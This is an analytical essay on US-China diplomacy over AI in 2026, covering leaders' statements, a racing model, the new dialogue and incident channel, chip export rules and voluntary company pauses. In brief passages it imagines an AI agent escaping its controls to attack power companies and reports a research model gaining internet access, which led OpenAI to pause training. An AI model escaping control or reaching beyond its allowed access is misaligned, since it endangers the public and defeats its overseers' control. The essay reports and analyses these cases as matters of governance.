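Asked on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, President Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted that some regulation was necessary but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising fears of things that he said would not happen. He expected AI to do far more good than harm and thought winning would help deal with the risks.

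Other American leaders give the danger more weight. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", but said that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for action to slow AI development. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that two senior Republicans in Congress, Brian Mast and Jim Banks, voiced concern in June about China eroding the American lead.

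Fear of China also shapes calls for caution. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry in September to slow down. But he said the United States could do so only to the extent that China would not catch up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that Trump had ordered a replacement for the term "artificial intelligence", and it hailed an era of "super intelligence". The new term covers AI in general, so its use is poor evidence that the government expects superintelligence in the narrower sense.

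President Xi Jinping has spoken more about control than about victory. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He also opposed applying national security too broadly to AI, presumably a reference to American export controls. People's Daily's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) adds that he asked how people could live alongside thinking machines and keep decisions made with algorithms secure.

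China is still competing despite these concerns. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, interprets Xi's presence at the conference as a sign that AI is becoming a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and do not see a moment of decisive strategic disadvantage approaching. He adds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there.

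All of this is weak evidence of what either leader would do in a crisis. Trump has reason to reassure voters and investors, and Xi gains by presenting China as the responsible power while it is behind in AI. Neither has publicly given a probability of catastrophe. Still, the American statements are consistent with a government that sees a large prize and a manageable risk, and in the models, that kind of government is the most likely to race.

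### Is there a single race to win?

Several analysts think the gains from winning the AI race are smaller than talk of victory implies. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) compares AI competition to both a sprint and a marathon, and measures long-run success by a country's gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. According to RAND's summary of the report, a country that lost the sprint could still pull ahead later by managing that harm better.

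Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even brilliant scientific ideas have to be tested and new products manufactured, so the leader's advantages would take years to build up, giving its rivals time to respond. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, gives MAIM as an example of hype about how AI will transform deterrence.

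Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They note that leading AI companies are planning for it and that governments cannot base their security on hoping those companies are wrong. Slow adoption across the economy is only a partial answer, because a country might not need new factories to use an AI-designed cyberweapon.

If the gradual view is right, the contest looks more like the repeated game, in which a country that cheats benefits for a year or two and then faces a rival that can still punish it. Restraint would be easier to sustain, though also less urgent. But both governments would have to believe the gradual view. Frelinger and Mueller attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and that expectation can drive a race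 even if it is false.

Both countries may end up racing even if only one government believes the prize is large. Suppose that both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and that the United States values victory at 120 and China at 40. China would rather hold back if the United States did, since mutual restraint is worth 30 to it and racing alone only 20. But the United States expects 84 from racing alone, so it races. China then expects −12 from staying out and 4 from racing, so it races too. If the United States also valued victory at 40, both would do better to hold back, provided each trusted the other to do the same.

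## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI development. Since 2023 they have promised to discuss its dangers, to warn each other about serious incidents, and to keep people involved in some military decisions. None of these promises is in a treaty, and neither side could verify the ones about weapons.

| Meeting | Promise | Form | What anyone could check |
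|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Government talks on AI risks | Separate statements by the two governments | Whether the talks took place (they did, once) |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Matching statements | Nothing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new AI dialogue | Chinese announcement | Whether the dialogue began (it did, in September) |
| Washington, September 2026 | Another session by the end of November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Separate statements with similar wording | Whether the session takes place and the channel opens |
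| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and "minimum guardrails" | Interviews with American leaders | Nothing |

### The first talks and the long gap

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024.

The two delegations were badly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, according to SecurityWeek. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that American officials saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing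 AI risks, while Chinese officials seemed to see them more as one way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had been.

The meeting produced no joint statement. Afterwards the White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American technology restrictions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of these early contacts modest. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another official dialogue.

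### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment.

This is still the clearest agreement the two countries have made about AI, but it required little of them, because neither was known to be planning to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. It also covers only the final decision. If software warned a president that missiles were on the way and left ten minutes to respond, a human would still decide, but based on the software's warning. To check even this narrow promise, each government would have to examine the other's nuclear command systems, which are among both countries' best-kept secrets.

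Draft wording at the NPT review conference in spring 2026 also called for human control of nuclear weapons, but negotiators dropped it, and the conference ended without agreement. The conference dealt with AI's role in nuclear command, and nobody was negotiating over who could develop AI.

Four of the five nuclear-weapon states had already accepted the principle elsewhere. The United States, Britain and France had endorsed it in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference, and China did so in Lima, though Russia took part in neither statement. The wording would therefore have committed those four to little new. Its removal suggests how hard it is to turn even an easy promise between leaders into a text that other states could hold them to.

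### Two accounts of the Beijing summit

President Trump visited Xi in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two countries had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that China gave no date for the dialogue and that the United States had made no similar announcement. Brookings reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke instead of a "protocol" on non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists.

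The difference matters because a protocol against non-state actors would restrict other people, while a dialogue between governments could in principle cover what they and their own companies do. Trump also mentioned "standard guardrails", but The Next Web reported that the two sides had not agreed on the record what these would cover. The summit produced no schedule, working group or signed text on AI.

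The United States has eased its controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China has suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. American officials cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, capped sales to China at half of Nvidia's US sales of the chip, and required a check on each shipment. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the leaders did not discuss chip export controls at the Beijing summit.

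### One agreement with two names

The new dialogue began in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place during the eighth round of economic and trade talks. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it.

Xi then came to Washington for a state visit. On the morning of 24 September, before the two leaders met, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). His account of China's position is hard to reconcile with The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), which reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted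 curbs.

The two governments announced the results separately. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly the same:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
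| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's new term for AI. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. This probably won't affect the talks in practice. But the governments would need common terms for anything they wanted to enforce, and an American text about limits on "super intelligence" could mean either a ban on one extreme kind of system or a rule for every chatbot.

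China's foreign ministry also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the results. Wang Zichen, of a research organisation in Beijing, whom the article quoted, thought that regular contact between officials could make the relationship more durable.

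### What would count as an incident?

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. A Tsinghua University scholar, summarised in the newsletter aisafetychina, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped its controls and began breaking into American power companies, American officials would see an attack from China. A quick warning through the channel, with technical details, might keep them from retaliating.

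Such a warning would work only if the Americans believed it. A government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to call it an accident. An honest government might also hesitate to report a failure, because doing so would reveal weaknesses in its systems to its rival. A channel can carry a message quickly, but it does not solve either problem.

The governments have not explained how they would use the channel. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

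Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to settle some of this in November. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries an account by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media outlet linked to Chinese state television, based partly on people involved in the talks. It lists three possible subjects:

- common grades of AI risk, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if it does not
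- a place for AI in wider exchanges, with more countries taking part

The second item goes well beyond a telephone line because it would require each country to report within a set time and penalize failure to do so. It would be the first promise about AI that either country could catch the other breaking, though it would not limit what either one built.

### Did the November session take place?

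By early December the session was not publicly known to have taken place. A picture caption in a 24 November column by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still gave November as the date for the next dialogue. Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

The November session may have taken place quietly, or the governments might count part of the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen is a poor substitute for a meeting of officials who could settle definitions and reporting rules. China's commerce ministry publicly confirmed the September session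 within days, so silence about the November one is mild evidence that it was delayed.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they had not discussed what those would be. He also said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control the technology, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). His position had changed slightly since September, when he wanted to leave AI as it was.

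The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

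As Bessent described it, the understanding covers much more than the Lima commitment, because armed forces use AI to choose targets, guide drones, plan supplies and sort intelligence. But it may also require less, since the leaders in Lima spoke of human control, and a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. If an officer approves a list of a hundred targets in two minutes, the software has in effect made the decision, even though the officer was involved. Udinmwen's report describes the agreement as covering major military decisions, which would be narrower than Bessent's "always".

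Even a precise version would be very hard to verify. The same drone can wait for a human order or attack without one, depending on its software, and its owner could change the software after inspectors left. Harack and colleagues expect this to be one of the military limits that remain difficult to check even after years of work.

### Chip controls on the day of the summit

On 16 November, the United States announced new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, which took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit between Trump and Xi. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that companies now need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

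The rule closes a large gap in the older controls. American officials could stop a chip from entering China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chip in a data centre abroad and train its models over the internet. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that if the Chinese developer Moonshot lost this access entirely, it expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more.

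If that estimate is right, an American rule aimed at China could slow a leading Chinese developer more than anything the two governments have agreed on, but it does not slow American companies. It also gives China a grievance to bring to the AI talks, and China has already broken off nuclear talks over another grievance, American arms sales to Taiwan. Brookings lists how the dialogue relates to chip controls among the issues the two governments still have to settle, along with open-source models and Chinese access to American models.

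Within a year, the United States also loosened limits on sales of the H200 chip and then restricted remote use. This makes chips a weak bargaining tool, because China would have little reason to accept limits on its AI in return for access that the next rule could take away.

### Whose rules for the world?

The two governments disagree more openly about international institutions. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for countering Chinese influence in such bodies. It said that some of their work promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

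Three days after the plan appeared, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. China presents such proposals as a way to give developing countries a voice. American officials who already suspect Chinese influence in standards bodies see a new organisation based in China as another channel for that influence. Their concern is reasonable, since the country that founds and hosts an organisation usually has a large say in its agenda. But the American position would also rule out the inspectorate that most draft AI treaties depend on, whoever ran it.

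After the September summit, the Chinese foreign ministry repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and promised to continue the dialogue with the United States, Xinhua reported. In November, the United States and nine other countries signed their own declaration on AI. Asked about it on 16 November, Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive" small groups, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

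The dialogue has continued despite this dispute because it creates no institution and binds no other country. That also limits what it can achieve, because a cap on AI would need the cooperation of the countries that make chips and host data centres, and the United States and China have no shared forum for involving them.

### Companies that stopped on their own

Some AI companies have shown more restraint than their governments. In July's open letter, employees asked for what ThePrint calls "pacing the frontier", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also called for a slower pace.

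OpenAI went further and stopped some of its own work twice. On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. From 20 September until 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

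These pauses show that a leading company can stop its largest projects at short notice and restart them. They are weaker evidence that anyone would accept a long halt. OpenAI chose the timing and length, in one case to deal with a particular failure, and competitors had no duty to wait. China would also have had to take the company's word that it had stopped. A US-China incident channel might cover an event like the research model's escape, but no threshold has been published, so nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it would have qualified.

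Companies that wanted to pause together would face a legal problem. Agreements to hold back a product are suspect under competition law because they usually harm customers. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

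In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share test results or warn each other about a dangerous model. It would be a weak basis for an agreement to stop training, because such an agreement affects what customers can buy. Companies would want a law or a government order before agreeing to that. An American order would leave Chinese developers free to continue.

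### Do talks lead to limits?

Supporters of the dialogue see it as the usual first step. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that the United States and China can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in talking. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from the two countries discuss safety at sea. Edelman has taken part in unofficial AI talks that Brookings and Tsinghua have led for seven years. He says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that these talks rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

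AI may also offer more room for agreement than nuclear weapons do. The two countries are not negotiating over nuclear weapons, but they have at least set up a dialogue on AI, and they share some threats. Neither gains if a terrorist uses an AI model to design a pathogen or if a company loses control of its model. The Tsinghua scholar calls a sweeping framework unrealistic but thinks the two could exchange methods for testing models, agree on terms and rehearse their response to an accident. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters (via ThePrint) that both sides want to be able to manage a crisis that crosses borders.

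The Cold War precedents are less encouraging than they look, because the United States and the Soviet Union were already negotiating about limits when they agreed on how to communicate. The United States and China are not negotiating about limits on AI. The superpowers set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban that August, but they had been discussing a test ban since 1958. In September 1971, eight months before SALT I, they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents. The accident agreement came out of the SALT talks, which had begun in 1969.

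The two countries' own record is a closer comparison, and it is worse. The maritime agreement did not prevent a crisis in 2001, when an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided. China called off meetings under the agreement in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Godek and Elmgren are right that such channels can last, but they do not necessarily lead to arms control. In 28 years, this one has not led to any limit on either navy.

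Sceptics can point to the record so far. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Trump has ruled out strong regulation, and nothing the two leaders have agreed has forced a company in either country to train a smaller model, delay a release or admit an inspector. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, did not expect the first meeting to solve any major problem. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that he expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

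The sceptics are right about the dialogue as it stands, but its supporters are making a claim about what it could become. Triolo's modest goal is a fair test of that claim, because governments cannot report, inspect or cap something they have not defined. If the next session produces a shared definition of a serious incident and a deadline for reporting one, the dialogue will have moved towards rules that one side can accuse the other of breaking. A harder test will come the first time a company's model causes damage in the other country and the company's home government must decide whether to admit it.
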